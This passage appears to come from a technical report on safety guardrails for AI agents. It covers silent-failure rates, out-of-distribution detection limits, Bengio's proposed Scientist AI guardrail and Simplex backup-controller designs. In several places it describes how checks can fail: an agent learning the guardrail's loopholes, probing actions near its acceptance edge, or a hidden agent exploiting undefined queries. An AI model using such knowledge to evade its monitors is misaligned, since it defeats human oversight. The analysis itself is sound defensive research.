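A second check helps most if its errors are independent of the first check's errors and of the agent. If two checks each let through 0.1% of unsafe proposals independently, only one in a million passes both, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 unsafe proposals passes falls from 63% to 0.1%. But if the checks have a tenth of their errors in common, for example because the same hypothesis is missing from both, that chance is about 10%.

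The loophole problem is harder to deal with, and Bengio and colleagues leave it open. If the agent trains against the guardrail's verdicts, the 0.1% will tend to rise. Training the agent without access to the verdicts would remove the most direct way to learn the loopholes, but an agent that shares training data or a model with the guardrail might still make the same mistakes.

### How small is the chance of a silent failure?

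In the accounting for total harm, silent failures contribute P(accept and unsound), which the example set at 0.0005. What a designer can justify entering there depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports for P(accept and unsound) |
|---|---|
| Every accepted run passed its diagnostics | No limit below P(accept) |
| A guaranteed upper bound below C for every accepted action | Zero, apart from errors in the software |
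| A proven mixing bound and a long enough run | Only the chance of an unlucky sample |
| No silent failures in n simulated decisions | At most about 3/n with 95% confidence, for similar decisions |

The first row is pessimistic even though diagnostics catch many failures, because turning a catch rate into a limit also requires knowing how often failures occur. If one decision in 100 involves a region like the one in the example, silent failures occur in about 0.009 of all decisions, 18 times the assumed figure.

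For most realistic models, the last row is the only practical option. Supporting a silent failure rate of 0.0005 takes about 6,000 simulated decisions without a silent failure. To recognise a silent failure, the designer needs the correct harm probability for each case, either from listing all the hypotheses or from guaranteed bounds. Computing the bounds for all 6,000 cases on one machine would take 65 hours at GuBPI's 39 seconds per case, or nearly a year at 84 minutes per case. Both methods also restrict the test to small models, where a sampler may be less likely to miss a region.

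Counting harm directly, as in calibration, takes less work and doesn't require an exact posterior. If 6,000 simulated decisions produce no harm, that puts an upper bound of 0.0005 on the rate of all harm after acceptance, including any from silent failures. The simulations should run the actual agent, with its retries, because a test on randomly chosen actions would miss the effect of selection.

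## What should the system do with a query outside its data or its model?

A simulated test can reveal errors only in situations that the simulator produces. A deployed system will also receive out-of-support queries, which are about situations that its data or its hypotheses don't cover. The query may be unlike the simulations used to train an inference network, the model may contain no hypothesis that fits the world, or the query may condition on something that is almost impossible under the model. The posterior can be narrow and wrong in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

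### A query unlike the training data

Suppose a valve bursts if it has a crack longer than 30 mm. A sensor reading equals the square root of the crack's length in millimetres, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the model, nearly all cracks are between 4 and 9 mm long, and one in 10 million is between 9 and 50 mm, with all lengths in that range equally likely. A network trained on 100,000 simulations from this model almost certainly had no cracks longer than 9 mm in its training data.

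For lengths between 4 and 9 mm, the formula "5 × reading − 6.1" gives the length to within 0.15 mm, so the network may learn that straight line, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 mm. If the sensor then reads 6, the network estimates a length of 23.9 mm and a harm probability of almost zero. But the exact posterior is centred on 36 mm, so the valve will almost certainly burst.

The model is adequate here, and a slower method such as MCMC could find the right answer. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software package for amortised inference, warns that a network can drift from the model's posterior when real data differ from the simulations.

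Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, observed this drift in a model of how quickly people make decisions. The network's posteriors nearly matched those from MCMC on clean simulated data, but differed considerably after the researchers contaminated a tenth of the responses, for example with the long delays that occur when people's minds wander.

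*PriorGuide* (2025) includes a simple support check for users who change the prior after training. The check sets a density threshold that only 0.1% of draws from the training prior fall below, then estimates how much of the new prior lies where the training prior's density is below that threshold. If an engineer began to suspect long cracks and moved the prior towards them, the check would warn them. But it examines only the prior, so it wouldn't flag the sensor reading of 6.

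### A world that no hypothesis describes

In the original valve example, pressure dips occur in 20% of tests on intact valves and 80% of tests on worn ones. Suppose the real valve is corroded, a condition the model doesn't include. Pressure dips in 40% of its tests, and it bursts half the time at full pressure.

Fifty tests produce 20 dips. Each dip favours "worn" by a factor of 4, and each test without a dip favours "intact" by the same factor. Together, the tests favour "intact" by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. With prior odds of 9 to 1, the posterior odds are more than 9 million to one. The harm estimate is 0.0001, a tenth of the permitted level, but the real risk is 0.5. Every ten further tests with four dips multiply the odds by 16, so collecting more data moves the posterior further towards the wrong answer.

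*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes this kind of structural error from a prior that gives too little weight to the right region and from observations outside the training simulations.

Some methods try to give useful answers despite a wrong model. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) groups them into robust summaries of the data, generalised forms of Bayesian updating, and explicit models of the error. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) aim at the hypothesis closest to the true distribution and prove that their inferences about it are valid. For the corroded valve, however, the closest hypothesis is "intact", so a valid inference about it would still lead to a burst. This can happen because two hypotheses can predict similar data but very different harm. According to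 *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025), the size of the gap between simulation and reality also doesn't by itself determine whether a correction is possible.

### A premise that almost never happens

Suppose a vibration sensor reads about 10 on an intact valve and about 9 on a worn one, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in both cases. An agent asks for the probability of harm given a reading of 30. That reading is extremely unlikely under both hypotheses, but it affects the posterior only through how likely it is under one hypothesis relative to the other.

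| Standard deviation for worn valves | Posterior odds | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 billion to 1 for "intact" | 0.0001 |
| 1.1 | 5 million to 1 for "worn" | 0.05 |

Raising the standard deviation for worn valves from 1.0 to 1.1 changes the answer from near-certain that the valve is intact to near-certain that it is worn. Thirty readings from worn valves would not be enough to tell these two values apart. Even if the calculation is exact, the answer therefore depends on the shape of the distributions far beyond any data.

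| Case | Would an exact calculation help? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Query unlike the training data | Yes | Use a slower inference method |
| No hypothesis fits | No | Use the fallback until someone improves the model |
| Near-impossible premise | No | Reject the query |

If there isn't time for a slower method, the fallback also has to take over when a query is outside the system's data. A robot's fallback may have to steer it back towards familiar states.

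### Comparing the data with the model's predictions

A posterior predictive check simulates data from the posterior and compares them with the real data. For the corroded valve, the posterior is almost entirely on "intact", but an intact valve produces 20 or more dips in 50 tests only 0.09% of the time, so the check would give a warning. It would also detect the network's error about the crack, because a crack of 23.9 mm should give a reading of about 4.9, 22 standard deviations below the observed 6.

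A prior predictive check simulates from the prior instead, so it doesn't need a posterior. Its result depends on what it compares. About 10% of simulated valves produce at least 20 dips, because worn valves usually produce about 40, so the corroded valve's count of 20 doesn't look unusually high. But only 0.2% of simulated valves give a count at least as improbable as 20, so a check that compares the probabilities of the counts reveals the problem.

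Schmitt and colleagues argue that posterior predictive checks are only an indirect test, because they depend on the quality of the posterior, and a posterior from a wrong model can look legitimate. Their own test examines the data before the network computes a posterior. The network first compresses each dataset into a few numbers, called summaries, and then turns the summaries into a posterior. Training pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. Real data that the model can't reproduce should then have unusual summaries.

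The test measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are summaries of simulated data, b and b′ are summaries of real data, and k is a similarity score that is high for summaries close together. With a suitable k, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. To set the limit, the researchers compare many batches of simulated data with each other and choose a value that only a small share of the resulting MMDs, such as 5%, exceed.

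The test usually has little power with a single dataset, and a run-time check may have only one. If an anomaly shifts one summary by two standard deviations, a test of that summary with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift about half the time with one dataset and 99% of the time with five. In a model of COVID-19 outbreaks, Schmitt and colleagues detected the mismatch almost every time with five datasets.

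The summaries may also leave out evidence of a problem. In one experiment, a network estimated two averages from 100 observations. Two summaries were enough for this task, but the test then missed errors in the assumed noise. With four summaries, the test detected these errors, but the incorrect noise assumption also caused larger errors in the estimates.

The experiment measured only the centre of the posterior, while the probability of harm often depends on the tails, so the errors the test missed could matter more for that probability than they did for the estimates. If the noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, the estimate's typical error is also about twice what the posterior indicates. An event three posterior standard deviations away then has a real probability of about 0.067, rather than the 0.00135 that the posterior gives.

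### Density scores and classifiers

Another approach is to train a generative model on ordinary inputs and reject inputs to which it assigns a low probability density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports a failure of this approach. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's analysis shows that for one type of model, no choice of parameters would remove the problem.

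A test that rejects low-density inputs can miss unfamiliar ones, partly because the densest point of a high-dimensional distribution can be very unlike a typical draw. Take a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour photograph. The log density of a typical draw is about 1,536 below the peak, give or take 39. An input of all zeros is at the peak, so it passes the test, although no realistic number of draws would produce anything like it. Rejecting unusually high densities as well would catch this input, but not an unfamiliar input whose density is typical.

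Other detectors use a classifier's confidence or its internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a mistake in principle, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether a standard distance score could pick out dogs. The score ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, because training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. The network with two summaries had the same weakness, since it kept only what its inference task required.

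Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian versions of these scores beat the standard versions on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when there were at most 5,000 training examples. But Li, Lu and colleagues examined Bayesian methods, larger models and more data, and concluded that none of them fixes the underlying problem. A better average ranking is useful, but it doesn't limit how often a detector will miss unfamiliar inputs.

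### When is detection provably impossible?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from ordinary examples alone. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors can achieve. This has to hold for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that it is impossible under either of these sets of conditions:

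- Any pair of distributions may occur, including pairs that overlap, and the class contains detectors that disagree about at least one input.
- The distributions never overlap, but the class has a finite VC dimension, it contains a detector that would reject any given input, and there is no limit on how many different inputs its detectors can accept.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way, and it is generally finite for standard neural networks. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, including one for bounded inputs and finitely many possible distributions of ordinary data. In that setting, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal both for the ordinary data and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

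*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between the in-distribution and OOD data doesn't guarantee that OOD detection is learnable, even with no restriction on the detectors and no fixed limit on the number of examples. After any finite sample, the space between the examples could still belong to either distribution.

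If unfamiliar inputs are known to always lie more than a distance τ from the region of ordinary ones, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly reject ordinary ones less often as training examples accumulate.

That may take a huge number of examples. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 may take 10^15 cells if each cell is no more than 0.1 across. The gap is also an assumption about unseen inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this kind. An agent that searches for actions near the edge of what the guardrail accepts would tend to remove the gap.

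### Guarantees from abstaining

Some theories guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by letting the learner abstain. They don't need the exchangeability that calibration requires, but they make other assumptions.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". Over a whole run, the chance of even one inaccurate answer must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound. An adversary may choose the inputs, but the true function must be among the learner's hypotheses, and the learner sees the correct output after each abstention.

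When the set of hypotheses is finite and there is no noise, the algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. It answers a query if those hypotheses all agree on the answer, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with |H| hypotheses it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

The paper's example is a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out if the instigator is present and the peacemaker is absent. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible assignments of the two roles, so the bound is five abstentions. A run might go like this:

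| Customers present | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Response | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 of 6 | Abstain | No fight | 4 |
| Ann and Bob | 1 of 4 | Abstain | Fight | 1 |

The remaining hypothesis is that Bob starts fights and Cal prevents them, so the algorithm never abstains again. With 20 customers, the algorithm has 380 hypotheses and abstains at most 379 times, although more than a million groups are possible.

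Now suppose that fights break out whenever Ann and Bob are both present, with or without Cal. Both observations fit this rule, but it isn't one of the hypotheses. When all three come in, the algorithm wrongly predicts peace instead of abstaining. It receives the outcome only when it abstains, so it can't correct itself. If the observations had eliminated every hypothesis, the algorithm could have detected the problem, but one wrong hypothesis survived. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the need for an exactly correct hypothesis a major limitation of the framework and studies a version that allows for approximation errors.

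The number of abstentions can also be very large. To learn a single probability to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner may need (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) abstentions. Learning a harm probability to within 0.001 with δ at 5% would take about 1.8 million. Learning a rule that requires several of 40 yes-or-no conditions to hold may take on the order of a million abstentions, while a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes. A system that falls back instead of acting usually doesn't find out whether the rejected action would have caused harm, so it may not get the feedback that the bound requires.

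The algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) doesn't need feedback, but it does need a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It trains a classifier, then looks for a second one that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until every classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples also agrees with it on all but a small share of the test inputs still accepted. The true function is one of these classifiers, so the first classifier can be wrong on at most that share.

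With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε* of new inputs from the test distribution, and rejects at most a fraction ε* of inputs like the training data. With d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, ε* is 3.4%, so the error bound is 6.8%. Lowering the error bound to 0.1% would take about 7.5 billion examples. Fewer are enough if the designer accepts more rejections, but for some classes no method can make the sum of errors and rejections shrink faster than √(d/n).

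The algorithm may reject every test input if they are all unfamiliar. The guarantee assumes that the correct label for a given input never changes and that the true function is in the class. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of 1% on both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below about 3.5%.

A batch is necessary because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely, and each copy looks normal by itself. A guardrail that judges actions one at a time has no batch. It could recheck past decisions at the end of each day, but that would be too late to prevent damage such as a burst valve.

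*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that accepts or rejects a whole test population at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, it either rejects the population or accepts it and returns a classifier whose error on that population is at most ε. If the test and training inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ, but it may reject after even a slight shift.

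One version compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the training and test inputs and rejects if they differ noticeably. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels. For a flat boundary between two classes in d dimensions, a refined method takes about d^(log 1/ε) steps if the training inputs are normally distributed. For some other kinds of boundary, such as those of convex regions, the running time must grow exponentially with d. If no function in the set being learned fits both the training and test data perfectly, the error bound must also include a multiple of λ, the smallest combined error that any of these functions achieves on the two.

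*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient guarantees of this kind to neural networks. But as *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) notes, the learner still accepts or rejects a whole population. If an accepted population has a 1% error rate, the most important query may be among the errors.

| Theory | What it needs | What it guarantees |
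|---|---|---|
| Li, Littman and Walsh | The truth among the hypotheses, and feedback after abstaining | Accurate answers, with at most \|H\| − 1 abstentions for a finite set without noise |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The truth in the class, labels that don't change, and a batch of test inputs | Accepted errors of at most 2ε*, and at most ε* of training-like inputs rejected |
| Klivans and colleagues | Training inputs with a known type of distribution, and a batch of test inputs | Error of at most ε after acceptance, plus a multiple of λ if no function fits perfectly |

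### Rejecting improbable premises

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail of the kind described earlier, blocking another AI's action if that action was too likely to violate at least one plausible interpretation of the safety specification.

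The proposal includes a rule for strange premises. The probability of harm given a premise X is

P(harm given X) = P(harm and X) / P(X)

If P(X) is zero, the conditional probability given X is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues (2025) worry that a hidden agent within the system could exploit this by choosing answers that influence events. They want the guardrail to reject impossible premises, and also those below a small probability threshold, especially if harm could result. The guardrail could pass doubtful queries to a person.

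One reason given for the threshold is numerical instability. In the vibration example, four readings of 30 have a joint density of about 10^−349 for an intact valve, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Using logarithms avoids the rounding, but the answer still depends on the far tails.

The proposal doesn't specify a threshold, but a simple error calculation suggests one. If the system's estimates of P(harm and X) and P(X) are each within η of the truth, their ratio is off by at most 2η divided by the estimate of P(X). To keep this error within ε, the system should reject any premise with an estimated probability below 2η/ε. For example, if η is one in a million and ε is 0.001, it would reject every premise with an estimated probability below one in 500. A network that estimates the ratio directly might do better, but if its training simulations follow the model's own probabilities,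 few will involve rare premises.

A fixed threshold also penalizes detail. A description of 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about 10^−30, however ordinary the situation. The system might do better to simulate descriptions of the same kind and reject a premise only if it is less probable than nearly all of them. This prior predictive check would be based on density, so it could still accept strange premises with typical densities.

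### Why a model can't report what it leaves out

Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that training may miss whole groups of good theories and that no feasible search could guarantee finding them all. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would make omissions less likely, but we still couldn't tell from the posterior whether the true theory was missing. Posterior probabilities sum to one, so the least bad hypothesis can receive nearly all the probability even if every hypothesis fits badly.

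One remedy is to add a hypothesis for "something else", but the designer has to specify what it predicts. In the valve example, suppose this hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and treats every possible number of dips as equally likely. Its posterior probability is 26% after 20 dips in 50 tests, and 98% after 40 dips in 100 tests. The designer still has to choose the probability of harm under "something else", and if that probability is at all high, the system will not open the valve.

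This works only because corrosion changed the number of dips. Suppose instead that a corroded valve dips in 20% of tests, exactly like an intact one, and still bursts half the time. Any check that uses only the dips will then raise an alarm equally often for both kinds of valve. If it has a false alarm rate of 1% on intact valves, it will detect only 1% of corroded ones. In general,

P(alarm if the truth is missing) ≤ P(false alarm) + D

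where D is the total variation distance between the data that the missing truth produces and the data that the model expects. No amount of computation can raise this limit. Only data that distinguish the two cases can, such as an inspection for rust, and someone has to think of collecting them.

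## How does a backup controller keep a physical system safe?

A moving machine has to do something after a rejection, unlike a valve that can stay shut while someone inspects it for rust. Control engineers therefore pair a capable controller they can't verify with a simpler one they can. The best-known such design is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while a system keeps running. Sha returned to it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

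Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, performs well but has no proof of safety. The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. The decision module lets the advanced controller act as long as the baseline controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise switches to the baseline controller. The decision module therefore applies the rejection rule, and the baseline controller is the fallback.

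The advanced controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 that levelled its wings and pulled out of a dive by itself after its student pilot passed out.

### Recoverable states

A system can satisfy every safety limit now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it would need about 200 metres to stop if it braked at 5 m/s². The decision module therefore has to check whether the state is recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on.

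Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region by two properties. It contains no unsafe states, and from any state inside it, the baseline controller's next command leads to another state inside it. Their example is a rover whose baseline controller simply brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with deceleration a, it stops within

v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the decision module acts only every half second and the advanced controller commands a constant speed, the car will travel another 10 metres before the next chance to brake. The command is therefore acceptable only if at least 50 metres of road are clear.

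With 45 metres of clear road, the car is still in a recoverable state, because it can stop in 40 metres if it brakes now. Holding its speed for another half second would make the state unrecoverable, so the decision module has to reject a command to do so. If the car accelerated at 3 m/s² instead, it would need about 57 metres.

The safety proof assumes that the system starts in the recoverable region, which contains no unsafe states. At each step, the decision module either accepts a command that keeps the system in the region or hands over to the baseline controller, which also keeps it there. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

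This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. This is an advantage over a calibrated threshold, which needs new calibration cases after each update.

The proof depends on the baseline controller and the physics. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 110 metres to stop instead of 50, and a decision module still set to 5 m/s² will accept commands that lead to a crash.

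### Certifying a plan at every step

Verifying a baseline controller in advance is often the hardest part of using one as a backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers have a standard method for this when the dynamics and safety limits are linear, but no direct one otherwise. Their Black-Box Simplex does not require advance verification, and both controllers may be wrong, because the decision module checks a complete backup plan before each action.

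Each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
3. The decision module checks the plan. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If not, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system keeps it and repeats it.

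The decision module may accept only plans that are permanently safe. A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within all its limits while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever, under any disturbance the model allows. A car's plan might end with "stay stopped", and an aircraft's with "keep circling".

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, an obstacle is 56 metres ahead, and the advanced controller always commands the car to hold its speed. Each new plan is to hold speed for half a second, then brake to a stop.

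| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Clear road (m) | Road the new plan needs (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 56 | 50 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 20 | 46 | 50 | Reject and brake |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 36.6 | 39.4 | Reject and brake |
| 1.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 30 | Reject and brake |
| 2.0 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 21.9 | Reject and brake |
| 2.5 | 10 | 16 | 15 | Accept |

At 0.5 seconds, the stored plan is the rest of the plan that passed the check at time 0. It needs 40 metres, and 46 are clear. The car would have braked the same way if the check had run out of time instead of rejecting the new plan. A failed or late check is harmless because the system already has a plan that passed one step earlier.

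This is attractive for a guardrail that relies on slow inference, because if a Markov chain missed its deadline, the system would lose some speed but still have a safe action.

### Safety and transparency

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. Under the safety theorem, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module is correct, meaning that it never accepts a plan that isn't permanently safe.

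The proof is again by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of a step. The decision module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. The system carries out the chosen plan's first command, which leads to a state within the limits, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there. The next step therefore also starts with a permanently safe plan.

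A decision module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, and the car would never go anywhere. The transparency theorem gives conditions under which the advanced controller's command always goes through:

- Every command from the advanced controller leaves the system in a state from which some permanently safe plan exists.
- The baseline controller always finds a permanently safe plan that begins with the proposed command if there is one.
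- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan and no others.

In the terms used for posteriors, the safety theorem requires a check with no silent failures, and the transparency theorem requires one that also has no false rejections. Real systems rarely meet the transparency theorem's conditions because the methods for predicting future states usually overestimate how far the system could stray. The check then rejects some safe plans, which hurts performance but not safety.

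The architecture also has to keep working when a controller hangs or crashes. A controller might get stuck in an infinite loop, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit, after which the decision module proceeds without a new plan. They also suggest running the two controllers on separate hardware so that a crash can't bring down the decision module.

### Robots and aircraft

In one simulated test, Mehmood and colleagues placed 12 robots around a circle with a radius of 10 units and sent each to the opposite side. Both controllers optimised a sequence of accelerations, and cutting the optimisation short could make them unsafe. The decision module rejected the proposed command 10 times and used the stored plan instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, which was above the required minimum of 1.7.

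Each plan ended with the robots moving in straight lines at constant speed. The decision module accepted a plan only if the robots stayed far enough apart during it and their straight paths afterwards didn't cross.

Strictly, that second condition isn't enough. If one robot is nearly stationary and another passes just behind it, their paths never cross, but the distance between them can still fall below 1.7. This didn't happen in the test, and it may be unlikely because the baseline controller sends the robots outwards. But the safety theorem assumes that the decision module is correct, and missing this case makes it incorrect.

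The second test used a detailed flight model of F-16s. The aircraft started around a large circle and flew towards its centre, where they would have collided. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for two aircraft, so the researchers adapted it to larger groups. They set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet.

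| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case illustrates transparency. The networks alone kept the aircraft more than a mile apart by pushing them far off course, while Black-Box Simplex diverted them less and still kept the required separation. With seven aircraft, the researchers changed the required separation to 1,000 and then 500 feet just by editing the check, whereas the original system would have needed new networks.

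Here the test for the end of a plan is sounder because it requires every pair of aircraft to have been moving apart for several seconds in nearly level flight. Two aircraft that are moving apart will continue to do so if they fly straight at constant speed.

Computing speed could be a problem in practice. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. With one processor per aircraft, it could simulate about 110 seconds of flight between decisions. With 15 aircraft sharing a single processor, it could simulate only about seven seconds for each, so many checks would run out of time and the aircraft would spend longer on their stored plans.

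Margins of half a foot or 0.024 units make sense only if the model is exact. Mehmood and colleagues also tried a version for seven robots that allows for errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and velocity. It computes every state the robots could reach, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. But the range of possible positions grows with time, because the plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't react to errors. After 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, the distance between two robots could be off by as much as 0.92, nearly 40 times the 0.024 margin in the 12-robot test.

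### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is safe, but it ends the mission. Black-Box Simplex returns control as soon as a new plan passes, which can lead to chattering, a rapid alternation between the two controllers. For example, the car in the earlier table is allowed to hold its speed at 2.5 seconds but loses that permission half a second later, when only 11 metres of road are left.

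Chattering, or rapid switching between controllers, can wear out machinery and make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable by itself. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, therefore require a minimum dwell time, during which the baseline controller settles the system before handing back control.

Phan and colleagues propose two other rules for returning control to the advanced controller. One simulates the advanced controller for several steps and returns control only if the decision module wouldn't have to intervene during them. The other waits until the system is far enough from the boundary of the recoverable region. Neither rule affects safety, because the decision module still checks every command afterwards.

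The system also retrains the advanced controller while the baseline controller is in charge. It simulates what the advanced controller would have done and penalises commands that lead out of the recoverable region. A test on balancing a pendulum compared this kind of penalty with a method that replaced each bad command during training and let the network learn from the replacement. Networks trained on replacements made unrecoverable commands from all 1,000 starting points, while networks trained with penalties made none.

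That works because the pendulum's recoverable region is known. With an approximate posterior, the same penalties could make the loophole problem worse.

Returning control too early is also more dangerous when the system relies on posterior samples. A new sampling run may miss the harmful region that caused the rejection, as it may when an action is resubmitted. The system should therefore keep the earlier samples or wait for new evidence about the world before it returns control.

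### Enlarging the recoverable region

A small recoverable region makes the baseline controller take over more often than necessary. Verification tends to produce small regions, because errors accumulate in the calculation and engineers have to treat every doubtful state as unrecoverable.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that enlarges the region where the baseline controller is known to be safe while the system runs. When the advanced controller is about to take the system out of this region, the method tries to prove that the baseline controller would be safe from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the method adds that state to the region, along with the states the baseline controller would reach from it. If not, the method searches for a patch, which is a short sequence of commands that leads back to the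 region, and adds it to the baseline controller once the patch is verified.

In tests with a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks, the method needed many proofs in the first lap but only about 40 per lap later on. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes. An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof took less than a second. When a new proof is too slow, the baseline controller can take over while it runs, and the result is available the next time.

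Trying to add more states at once had mixed results:

| Size of the area in each proof | Successful extensions | Times the baseline controller took over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

A larger region doesn't stop chattering. In another test, an advanced controller kept adding water to two connected tanks. The region grew a little, and then control switched rapidly back and forth while the tanks were nearly full.

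Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several baseline controllers to keep a delivery robot within one metre of its path. A slow controller can recover from more states but usually takes longer than a fast one, so the robot can start its recovery with the slow controller and then switch. The researchers also compute separate safe regions for different path curvatures, so the robot doesn't have to prepare for a sharp bend when the path curves gently. The decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 available.

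They tested the system by introducing steering faults into the advanced controller. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. They then repeated the test on circular paths in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip, and on the real robot.

| Steps ahead | Largest deviation in the realistic simulator (m) | Largest deviation of the real robot (m) |
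|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The proof was valid for the equations it used, but the real robot didn't follow them closely enough. Looking 15 steps ahead kept the robot within the limit in every set-up, although this number came from trial and error and no proof covers it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and delays in the verification.

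### When the backup relies on the same posterior

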